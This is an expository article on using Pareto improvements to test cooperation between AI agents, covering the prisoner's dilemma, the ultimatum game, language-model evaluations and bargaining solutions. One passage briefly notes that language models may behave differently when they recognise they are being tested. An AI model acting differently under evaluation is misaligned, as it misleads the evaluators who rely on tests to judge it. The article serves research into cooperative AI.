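# Seeking Pareto improvements as a test of cooperation in general-sum games

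## Games with mixed motives and the Pareto comparison

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When no such change is possible, the outcome is Pareto-efficient. Both terms are named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist. Economists use the idea to compare outcomes without deciding whose interests count for more. Researchers who study cooperation between artificial agents have taken it up as a possible test of cooperation. An agent would count as cooperative if it looks for changes that help someone and harm nobody, or if it moves a group toward outcomes where no such changes remain.

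### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision makers act and the result for each depends on what all of them do. A modeller specifies a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. It can be a single action or a set of probabilities over actions, in which case the player's payoff is an average weighted by those probabilities.

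Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much a player wants each outcome. They need not be money or reflect only selfish wants. *Games in Normal Form* (2008), the opening of Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham's textbook *Essentials of Game Theory*, points out that a self-interested agent has its own description of which states of the world it likes, and that this description can include good things happening to others. If a player cares about the other player, that concern is therefore already included in the player's payoffs.

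Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff at every outcome. Two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules are close to this case, since each only wants both to pick the same side. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total at every outcome, so with two players one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines general-sum games as those with no restriction on payoffs, but the cases of interest are mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts nearly all dealings between people in this category,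 including those within families and sports teams.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for every player, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

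| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 gets more by defecting either way, and the same holds for player 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, at (1, 1). Both players would rather have (3, 3). Any payoffs in the same order produce the same conflict.

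Explaining precisely what is wrong with (1, 1) requires a rule for comparing outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, distinguish two versions of this rule. Here $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff at outcome $a$.

- Outcome $a'$ is a *weak* Pareto improvement on $a$ if $u_i(a') \geq u_i(a)$ for every player $i$.
- It is a *strict* Pareto improvement if, in addition, $u_i(a') > u_i(a)$ for at least one player.

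Under the weak definition, every outcome is a Pareto improvement on itself, so a change that does nothing qualifies. From here on, "Pareto improvement" without an adjective means the strict one. Some writers use a more demanding definition that requires every player to gain. A move from (2, 2) to (2, 3) is a strict improvement in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's sense but doesn't meet this definition, because the first player gains nothing.

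One outcome *dominates* another if moving from the second to the first is a Pareto improvement. A feasible outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of payoff combinations that efficient outcomes produce.

In the prisoner's dilemma, (3, 3) dominates (1, 1). Nothing dominates (3, 3), because any outcome that gives one player more than 3 gives the other 0. Nothing dominates (5, 0) either, because player 1 already has the highest payoff in the table, and any change that helps player 2 lowers player 1's payoff. The same reasoning applies to (0, 5) with the players reversed. Three of the four outcomes are therefore efficient, including two in which one player exploits the other. Leyton-Brown and Wright remark in their lecture slides, *Nash Equilibrium*, that the game's only equilibrium is also its only dominated outcome.

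### A partial order

The Pareto comparison is a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, which form six pairs, and the comparison ranks only one of them, (3, 3) over (1, 1). In each of the other five pairs, the two players prefer different outcomes.

On a graph with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, each outcome is a point. An outcome dominates every point directly below it, directly to its left, or both below and to the left. It is not comparable with points to its upper left or lower right. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook unit, draws this graph for two farmers choosing between a harmless and a harmful method of pest control, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This game has the same three efficient outcomes.

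That unit also cautions that an efficient outcome is not always better than an inefficient one, even by the Pareto comparison. The exploitative outcome (5, 0) is efficient and (1, 1) is not, yet (5, 0) does not dominate (1, 1), because player 2 is worse off. Players can therefore reach the frontier by a step that is not a Pareto improvement. An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal. In CORE Econ's example, a distribution of food that leaves some people starving is efficient as long as someone eats all of it and enjoys it even a little, since feeding the hungry would mean taking food from others.

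In a two-player constant-sum game, any change that helps one player hurts the other, so every outcome is efficient and the Pareto comparison cannot rank one above another. In a common-interest game, all efficient outcomes give the same payoffs, so the frontier is a single point and the players' only difficulty is reaching it together. Between these extremes are general-sum games in which the frontier can have several points and some outcomes still fall short of it.

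### What the players can reach, and what happens if they do not agree

Whether an outcome is efficient depends on the feasible set, which contains all the payoff combinations the players can bring about together. For a single play of the prisoner's dilemma with no randomizing, that set is the four points in the table. If the players can agree to let a coin or a die choose among outcomes, every weighted average of the four points is also feasible, and the set becomes a four-sided region with those points at its corners. Its Pareto frontier consists of two straight edges, one from (0, 5) to (3, 3) and one from (3, 3) to (5, 0).

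Whether mutual cooperation is efficient can depend on whether the players can choose between outcomes at random. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, a fair coin toss to decide which player exploits the other gives each player 3.5 on average. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 3, so it is no longer on the Pareto frontier. Some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude such cases by requiring that mutual cooperation give each player more than that coin toss would. The version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meets this requirement, since the toss would give each player only 2.5 on average.

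Bargaining theory adds a disagreement point, the payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement. The surplus is what they can gain together over that point. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers of learning systems have to specify the disagreement point but usually leave it implicit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious choice is mutual defection, (1, 1), and moving to mutual cooperation, (3, 3), gains each player 2.

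A player who defects also gets at least 1, whatever the other does. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least what that player could secure without the others' agreement. At the exploitative outcome (5, 0), player 2 gets less than the 1 guaranteed by defecting, so the outcome is efficient but not individually rational.

Individual rationality still allows many efficient outcomes, including very unequal ones. If the players can agree to randomize, the part of the efficient frontier that gives both at least 1 runs from (1, 4⅓) through (3, 3) to (4⅓, 1). At either end, one player takes the entire surplus and the other is no better off than under mutual defection.

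### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

The prisoner's dilemma has one outcome that most people would call cooperative, but many situations don't. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) uses a small game to isolate this difficulty. Two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but neither gets any value from going alone.

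| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains from a mismatch, so the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma is absent. Both matched outcomes are Nash equilibria. Both are also Pareto efficient, because moving from Bach to Stravinsky lowers player 1's payoff by two units, and moving the other way lowers player 2's by one.

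Without randomization, the frontier is the two matched points, (2, 2) and (4, 1). If the players can agree on a lottery, the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1), and the frontier is the straight edge from (2, 2) to (4, 1). A fair coin flip between those two points gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5). As the lottery shifts toward (2, 2), player 1 gives up two units for every unit player 2 gains.

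The Pareto comparison ranks four of the six pairs of outcomes in this game, more than in the prisoner's dilemma, because each match dominates each mismatch. The two mismatches are tied. The remaining pair, Bach against Stravinsky, is unranked, and it is the only pair the players disagree about. Stastny and colleagues call a game of this kind a bargaining problem because it has several efficient equilibria and the players have conflicting preferences over them. Bargaining solutions are rules for settling such conflicts by picking one efficient outcome, though they do not all pick the same one.

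The natural disagreement point is (0, 0), the result of a mismatch, which is lower than what each player could secure alone. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach one third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee an average of 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. Both matched outcomes give each player more than these amounts, so both are individually rational, and individual rationality does not help to choose between them either.

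### Why no comparison between persons is needed

The sum of the players' payoffs depends on an arbitrary choice of units, so we can't conclude that Bach is better than Stravinsky just because its total is 5 and Stravinsky's is 4.

A utility function represents one player's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Those preferences fix the function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can replace every payoff $x$ by $ax + b$, with $a$ greater than zero, without changing which preferences the function represents. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by 3, the matched outcomes become (4, 3) and (2, 6), and Stravinsky now has the higher total, 8 against 7, even though neither player's preferences have changed. To defend either total, we would need a reason to think that a unit of player 1's utility is worth the same as a unit of player 2's, and the players' preferences do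 not provide one.

The Pareto comparison avoids the problem because each inequality in its definition compares a single player's payoffs at two outcomes. If $u_i(a') \geq u_i(a)$, then $a_i u_i(a') + b_i \geq a_i u_i(a) + b_i$ for any positive $a_i$ and any $b_i$, which can differ between players. Rescaling payoffs in this way can't change the result, so the multiplied game has the same efficient outcomes as the original.

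Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Games in Normal Form*, explain the Pareto comparison with money. Suppose someone is paid in several currencies and doesn't know any of the exchange rates. Ten units of currency A and three of B are certainly better than nine of A and three of B, but the person can't tell whether they are better than nine of A and four of B.

The Pareto comparison leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked because it does not weigh one player's payoffs against another's. A change that greatly benefits one player and slightly harms another is not a Pareto improvement, since judging the benefit larger than the harm already requires comparing the two players. Any measure that gives partial credit for coming close to the Pareto frontier, or that adds payoffs together, also requires such a comparison, so its results can change with the units used for each player's payoffs.

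### Why builders of AI agents want a measurable definition

Software agents increasingly act for particular people or organizations, called their principals. When two agents meet, their principals may want different things. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy them without coordinating. Even if each system serves its own company faithfully, the two might miss a deal that both companies would have wanted.

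One way to test for this failure is to have agents play games like the two above. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that such trials are weak evidence about real deployments. Language models react strongly to how a tester words the situation, their training data probably included the classic games, and they may behave differently when they recognize a test. An agent may also cooperate only because it is a poor strategist. Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents and studying how each affects the outcome. The list of properties includes the question "Does the agent proactively search for potential Pareto improvements?", though Tilli does not assume that every listed property is desirable. The foundation also asks applicants to distinguish capabilities from propensities. That distinction matters here because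 an agent may be able to find a mutually beneficial trade but tend not to propose it.

Evaluators already use related ideas. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests language-model agents in scenarios where they can reach their own goals only by finding and achieving mutual gains. The background characters they meet include naive altruists, stubborn types and conditional cooperators. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests 41 language models in six behavioral economics games. It treats play near the Pareto optimum as a sign of effective cooperation and play near the Nash equilibrium as a sign of individualism.

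That second reading works when an evaluator has already chosen one efficient outcome as the cooperative benchmark. Being close to the Pareto frontier is not enough to support it, because in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against a partner that always cooperates produces an efficient outcome in every round.

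## What it could mean for an agent to seek Pareto improvements

The Pareto comparison ranks outcomes, but a test of cooperation has to evaluate agents. *Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky" and treats it as an open research question. Part of the difficulty is that people must also want to use the agent. The foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. A definition based on Pareto improvements looks promising here because it never requires an agent to accept a loss. At least four such definitions are possible.

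| Test | The agent passes if | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | its games end on the Pareto frontier | every feasible outcome |
| Acceptance | it agrees to any change that leaves it no worse off, harms nobody else and helps someone | what happens if it refuses |
| Search | it looks for such changes and proposes them | the current or expected outcome |
| Equilibrium | it reaches a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates | the game's other equilibria |

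### The outcome test

An evaluator needs only the feasible set and the final payoffs to apply the outcome test. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only mutual defection fails the test, so both players pass when one exploits the other. Garrido-Merchán uses the same game to show how much common criteria differ. The equilibrium, mutual defection, has a total payoff of 2, while the largest available total is 6. Maximizing either the total or the worse-off player's payoff selects mutual cooperation.

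The test gives odd results for fixed strategies too. An agent that always cooperates passes whatever its partner does, since (3, 3) and (0, 5) are both efficient. An agent that always defects passes if its partner cooperates and fails if its partner defects. The result depends on both agents, so isolating one agent's contribution also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

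It also matters whether the evaluator looks at single rounds or averages. If two players take turns exploiting each other, every round's outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but each player averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 each would get by always cooperating.

### Why one player cannot make the improvement alone

If both players are defecting and only player 1 switches to cooperation, player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and player 2's rises from 1 to 5. The switch is generous, but it is not a Pareto improvement because player 1 is worse off. Both players gain only if they both switch to cooperation, which gives each a payoff of 3.

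A single player can't make a Pareto improvement from the other three outcomes either, so an agent that made only unilateral Pareto improvements would stay wherever it started.

The criterion therefore has to cover joint changes, which players usually reach by proposing and agreeing to them. Agreeing is not enough in this game, since a player who promises to cooperate can still get 5 by defecting. A useful acceptance test has to check whether the agent does what it agreed to. In a single round with no communication, an evaluator cannot tell whether a defector would have kept a joint agreement.

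Unilateral cooperation is better classified as altruism, which the Cooperative AI Foundation lists as a separate property and describes as accepting a material loss to benefit others.

### The acceptance test and the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Every division of the full sum is efficient, and refusal is the only inefficient result.

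Suppose the proposer has 100 dollars and offers the responder 1. Accepting gives (99, 1), with the proposer's payoff first, and refusing gives (0, 0). Accepting is a Pareto improvement on refusing, so the responder must accept to pass the test. The responder must also accept an offer of zero, since the responder loses nothing and the proposer gains 100. Under a stricter rule that required every player to gain, the responder could refuse zero but would still have to accept one dollar.

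People do not behave this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Refusals were less common when the sum or the offered share was larger. The overall refusal rate is low because proposers rarely make very low offers. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier experiments in which most offers were between 30 and 50 percent and almost none were below 20 percent.

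Most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a review of ultimatum experiments. Participants in a brain-imaging study, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, refused 88.1 percent of offers of one euro out of ten, 75.8 percent of offers of two and 56.7 percent of offers of three. In *Music-induced Mood Biases Decision Strategies during the Ultimatum Game*, 73 percent of participants refused every offer of one tenth, and all of them accepted every even split. In experiments in Papua New Guinea described by CORE Econ, responders commonly refused even offers of more than half the money, perhaps to avoid a very unequal result or a social debt.

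### Is refusing uncooperative?

One defense of the responder is that money is not utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares language models with people, notes that refusing low offers becomes rational once utility includes fairness or self-respect. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a widely used formula for such preferences. If player $i$ receives $x_i$ and the other player receives $x_j$, then

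$$u_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures how much player $i$ dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ how much they dislike being ahead. A responder offered a share $s$ below one half gets $s - \alpha(1 - 2s)$ from accepting and zero from refusing, so they gain by accepting only if $s$ is greater than $\alpha/(1 + 2\alpha)$. That threshold is 25 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.5, a third when it is 1, and 44 percent when it is 4.

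Capraro and colleagues report Fehr and Schmidt's estimates that $\alpha$ is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for another 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. By these estimates, 70 percent of responders would be worse off accepting an offer of 1 percent than refusing it, so their acceptance would be a Pareto improvement in money but not in utility.

This defense can make the acceptance test uninformative, because if an evaluator infers a responder's dislike of inequality from the refusals themselves, every refusal will be consistent with the test. The evaluator needs separate evidence about what the responder wants.

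The formula also omits what the proposer could have done instead, which responders care about. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, participants faced the same division, eight for the proposer and two for themselves, but the proposer's alternative varied. They refused most often when the alternative was an even split. *Reciprocity models revisited* extended the comparison to twelve games and found that preferences over the final division alone could not explain the pattern of refusals. Responders seem to react partly to the proposer's choice, which a utility function defined only on the two final payoffs cannot capture.

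A second defense rests on the effects of being willing to refuse. A proposer who cares only about money should offer the smallest possible amount to a responder who accepts everything. The experiment by Capraro and colleagues suggests that the threat of refusal matters to some proposers. Each proposer divided 40 cents in an ultimatum game. In a second game, the same person received 30 cents and could give some of it to a partner who had 10 cents and could not refuse. In each of two groups, of 172 and 198 people, 42 offered an even split in the ultimatum game but gave nothing in the other.

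A principal may also want an agent to refuse. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people who judged decisions in the ultimatum game found refusals by a language model acting for a person no less appropriate than refusals by a person.

A refusal still wastes the whole sum, which happens in about one game in six on average. But the evidence does not support calling responders uncooperative for turning down 1 percent. They may accept a wide range of other divisions, and most people would also turn down 1 percent.

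### Better than what?

Every Pareto improvement is an improvement on some baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the result of a test. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the baseline in the ultimatum game with twelve open-weight language models, most of them small. The models responded to nine offers ranging from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Responders who refused an offer got nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered version, so in the altered version accepting less than 40 left them worse off than refusing.

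Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically for reasoning, moved its threshold to the right place. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing. It passes the acceptance test perfectly in the ordinary game, but the altered game shows that it was not responding to the payoffs. Although these models are well behind the strongest current systems, an evaluator can test any agent this way by changing the value of refusing and checking whether the agent's decisions change with it.

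The baseline might be the status quo, the disagreement point or the outcome the players expect.

If the baseline is the status quo, an agent can pass the acceptance test while protecting an unfair advantage. Suppose player 1 is already exploiting player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of (5, 0). Moving to (3, 3) lowers player 1's payoff by two, so player 1 can refuse and still pass. If the baseline is mutual defection, the same proposal improves both players' payoffs, and player 1 must accept it to pass. A player can also manipulate a status quo baseline by first making the other player worse off and then offering to undo the damage.

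Using each player's expectations as the baseline causes a different problem. In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 expects both to choose Bach, with payoffs (4, 1), and player 2 expects both to choose Stravinsky, with payoffs (2, 2). Player 1 will then reject anything below 4 and player 2 anything below 2, but no feasible outcome gives them both that much. Even a fair coin toss between the concerts, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5), falls short of both expectations. Both players can pass the test by their own baselines while refusing every proposal and ending up with nothing.

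The Pareto frontier depends only on the feasible set, not on a baseline. But an evaluator who wants the outcome test to exclude exploitation has to add a baseline in the form of a minimum payoff for each player, such as the 1 that a player can guarantee by defecting.

### Finding improvements and wanting them

An agent can pass the acceptance test by responding to others' proposals, but it must take the initiative to pass the search test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties, which came out of a 2025 workshop, places proactive search under strategic intelligence, along with the ability to compute equilibria and assess coalitions. It lists altruism and spite separately, under motivation.

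That arrangement separates ability from willingness, which a single game tends to mix. To measure ability, an evaluator can give the agent everyone's payoffs and a baseline, ask it to list the Pareto improvements on the baseline, and check the list against a computed answer. To measure willingness, the evaluator can show the agent an improvement and see whether the agent proposes or accepts it. A third trial would record whether the agent starts looking for improvements without being prompted.

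These results can differ. An agent that wants to finish ahead of its partner may find a mutual gain and keep quiet about it because the partner would gain more. A willing agent may miss gains because there are too many possibilities to check. For example, a negotiation over ten issues with five options each has nearly ten million possible packages. In the ultimatum game, Qwen3-8B appeared willing but showed no sign of having worked out what it was accepting.

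The search test does not measure how a proposal divides the surplus. A proposer who offers 1 percent of the money and keeps the rest has still found and proposed a Pareto improvement on both players getting nothing.

### The equilibrium test

A more formal line of research defines successful cooperation through Nash equilibria. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposed a first version of this definition. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) developed it for agents that do not know each other's payoffs. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applied it to AI assistants that work with people over long periods.

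All three papers use the *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium*, an equilibrium for which no other equilibrium gives both players strictly more. An outcome that is not an equilibrium could still give both players more. The definition is also weaker than ordinary Pareto optimality, since an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2) can qualify even when another has payoffs (2, 3).

Two agents are *compatible* if they do nearly as well together as in some equilibrium of this kind. More exactly, over $T$ rounds of a game there must be, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium $s^*$ such that

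$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(s^*) - u_i(a_t)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

for both players, where $a_t$ is the pair of actions in round $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. The 2023 version required this of only one player. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium pays (1, 1). Exploitation at (5, 0) meets the 2023 condition because player 1 does well enough, but it fails the later one because player 2 falls short by 1.

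Compatibility works well in pure coordination problems. If two players get 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, then (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, but only (A, A) is Pareto-optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection satisfies compatibility because there is no other equilibrium to compare it with.

A second requirement, *consistency*, makes this worse. An agent is consistent if its average regret stays small. Regret is how much more the agent could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout, assuming the partner's actions stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate in every round each have an average regret of 2, because constant defection would have scored 5 per round instead of 3. This assumes the partner would have kept cooperating, when it might have retaliated. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge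 that consistency can rule out Pareto-optimal outcomes and give this game as their example.

The same gap appears in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), where two agents plan routes to separate goals and can cooperate along part of the way. One example has three equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In the one that is fastest for the second agent, both take a detour. A shorter shared route would be better, but it is not an equilibrium.

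Loftin and colleagues measure how well an AI system cooperates with a partner by its *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in their worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 2's worst such equilibrium is Bach, where player 2 gets 1. If player 1 always insists on Bach and player 2 gives in, player 1 has zero altruistic regret. If the benchmark were player 2's better equilibrium, the regret would be 1 per round.

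Compatibility also depends on who the partner is. Loftin and colleagues describe a population whose members open each game with a coded sequence of moves to signal their preferences to each other. If a partner gets the code wrong, members switch to a cautious strategy. An outsider who has to guess $k$ moves, each from $N$ actions, succeeds with probability $1/N^k$, or one in 1,024 for ten moves with two actions. So every member can pass the test with every other member and still fail to cooperate with a capable newcomer.

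### Cooperative equilibrium in Pareto solvable games

In Capraro and colleagues' approach, players instead expect a minimum payoff from cooperation and rule out anything less. Each player considers two arrangements, acting alone and acting as a team. The value of an arrangement to a player is the average of the player's worst payoff if the other player sticks to it and worst payoff if the other deviates, weighted by the probability of each. A two-player game is *Pareto solvable* if the same arrangement has the highest value for both players. They then consider only strategies that give each of them at least the value of that arrangement to them, and a *cooperative equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.

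In the ultimatum game, acting alone is worth nothing to either player, since one possible equilibrium is an offer of zero followed by a refusal. Acting as a team means an even split, but the proposer is tempted to offer less. The model assumes a probability of one half that this happens, with an offer of zero as the worst case, so teamwork is worth $0.5 \times 50\% = 25\%$ of the money to the responder. The restricted game therefore excludes offers below 25 percent, which is consistent with the high refusal rates for such offers. This gives the responder a minimum share for cooperating, whereas under the acceptance test the responder would take 1 percent.

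The model also predicts that proposers will offer 25 percent of the money plus whatever they would give to a partner who already has that 25 percent and cannot refuse. The purpose of the experiment with 40 cents was to test this prediction. It was exactly right for 43 percent of proposers in one group and 38 percent in the other. The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 80 percent, but that counts roughly everyone except the people who split evenly in one game and gave nothing in the other.

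A Pareto solvable game need not have an efficient cooperative equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model's formula again gives a probability of one half that the other player deviates. Teamwork therefore gives each player $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.5$, more than the 1 from acting alone, so the game is Pareto solvable. But in the restricted game, each player reduces cooperation until the other gets only the minimum of 1.5. Both end up cooperating only about 18 percent of the time, and each gets half the payoff of full cooperation.

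Kantian equilibrium, a concept from the economist John Roemer, guarantees efficiency. In its multiplicative form, no player would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. But *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) proves that, in the class of games it studies, a designer can turn any efficient outcome into such an equilibrium by setting lower bounds on the players' actions. Whoever sets the bounds can therefore choose how the players divide the gains.

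## Choosing among efficient outcomes: the main bargaining solutions

To choose among the efficient lotteries in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players need a principle beyond the Pareto comparison, such as equal gains or the largest total payoff. A bargaining solution is a rule that applies such a principle to any feasible set and disagreement point.

In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what rational bargainers will agree on from using it to recommend an agreement to them, as an arbitrator would. Scoring an agent against a rule treats the rule as a recommendation, so evidence that it predicts behavior well is not enough to justify the score.

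In the table below, $d_i$ is player $i$'s payoff at the disagreement point, and $a_i$ is the most that player could get from any agreement that leaves no player worse off than at the disagreement point.

| Rule | What it maximizes | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | the product $(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$ | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of the two ratios $(u_i - d_i)/(a_i - d_i)$ | (3, 1.5) |
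| Egalitarian | the smaller of the two gains $u_i - d_i$ | (2, 2) |
| Utilitarian | the total $u_1 + u_2$ | (4, 1) |

To check the last column, suppose the players choose Bach with probability $p$ and Stravinsky otherwise, with disagreement at (0, 0). Their average payoffs are $2 + 2p$ and $2 - p$. The total is $4 + p$, which is largest when they always choose Bach. The smaller payoff is $2 - p$, which is largest when they always choose Stravinsky. The product is $4 + 2p - 2p^2$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$, a fair coin toss. The coin toss is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because the most the players could get is 4 and 2 respectively, and it gives each of them three quarters of that.

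### Nash's rule and why its axioms force the product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Instead of describing how they would negotiate, Nash listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable result should meet:

- *Efficiency.* The players do not settle for an outcome when another would be better for both.
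- *Symmetry.* If the feasible set looks the same from both sides, the players get equal payoffs.
- *Scale invariance.* A positive affine transformation of one player's utility does not change which agreement the rule selects.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the players would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximize the product of the players' gains. The proof starts by setting the disagreement point to (0, 0) and choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have a total above 2. If one did, the players could mix a small probability of it into (1, 1) to get a lottery with a product greater than 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1).

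The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$, so it fits inside a larger symmetric set whose frontier is part of that line. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry together select (1, 1). The feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence the players still choose it when the other outcomes are removed. By scale invariance, the corresponding outcome is the solution in the original units.

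In Bach or Stravinsky, the Nash solution follows without the independence axiom. The game is asymmetric only in its payoff units, so dividing player 1's payoffs by 2 turns the payoffs from the two concerts into (2, 1) and (1, 2) and makes the feasible set symmetric. The first three axioms then select the coin toss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also satisfies these three axioms, so it selects the same outcome.

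The egalitarian and utilitarian rules reach different answers because they treat those units as meaningful. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a division at the core of bargaining theory between the view that utilities only represent preferences and the view that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

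Nash's rule compares percentage changes in the players' gains, so it doesn't have to compare their units of utility. A small shift along the frontier raises the product of the gains if one player's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the trade the rule selects, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so including it lowers the sum of their gains. But it raises Jack's gain from 4 to 5, or 25 percent, and lowers Bill's from 14 to 12, or about 14 percent, so the product rises from 56 to 60.

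### Independence against monotonicity

Nash defended the independence axiom by arguing that if two people would agree on one outcome from a large set, they should also be willing to rule out some of the others in advance, as long as the one they want remains available. Critics reply that rejected options can still affect what each side may fairly ask for.

A pair of feasible sets shows what is at stake. Both have disagreement at (0, 0) and allow lotteries.

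- $S$ has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).
- $T$ has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.7).

$T$ contains all of $S$, and for any payoff to player 1, the most player 2 can get is at least as high in $T$ as in $S$. Since $S$ is symmetric, Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75) in $S$. In $T$, the efficient outcomes lie on the line $u_2 = 1 - 0.3u_1$, and the product $u_1(1 - 0.3u_1)$ increases until $u_1$ reaches 1, so Nash's rule selects (1, 0.7). Player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though player 2's opportunities have improved.

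Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected to results of this kind and replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. As Kıbrıs states the axiom, a player should not end up with less when the feasible set expands without changing the other player's best available payoff. Combined with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, this axiom also leaves only one rule, which gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain. Each player's best payoff is 1 in both $S$ and $T$, so the rule selects equal payoffs. Both players' payoffs rise from 0.75 in $S$ to $1/1.3$, or about 0.77, in $T$.

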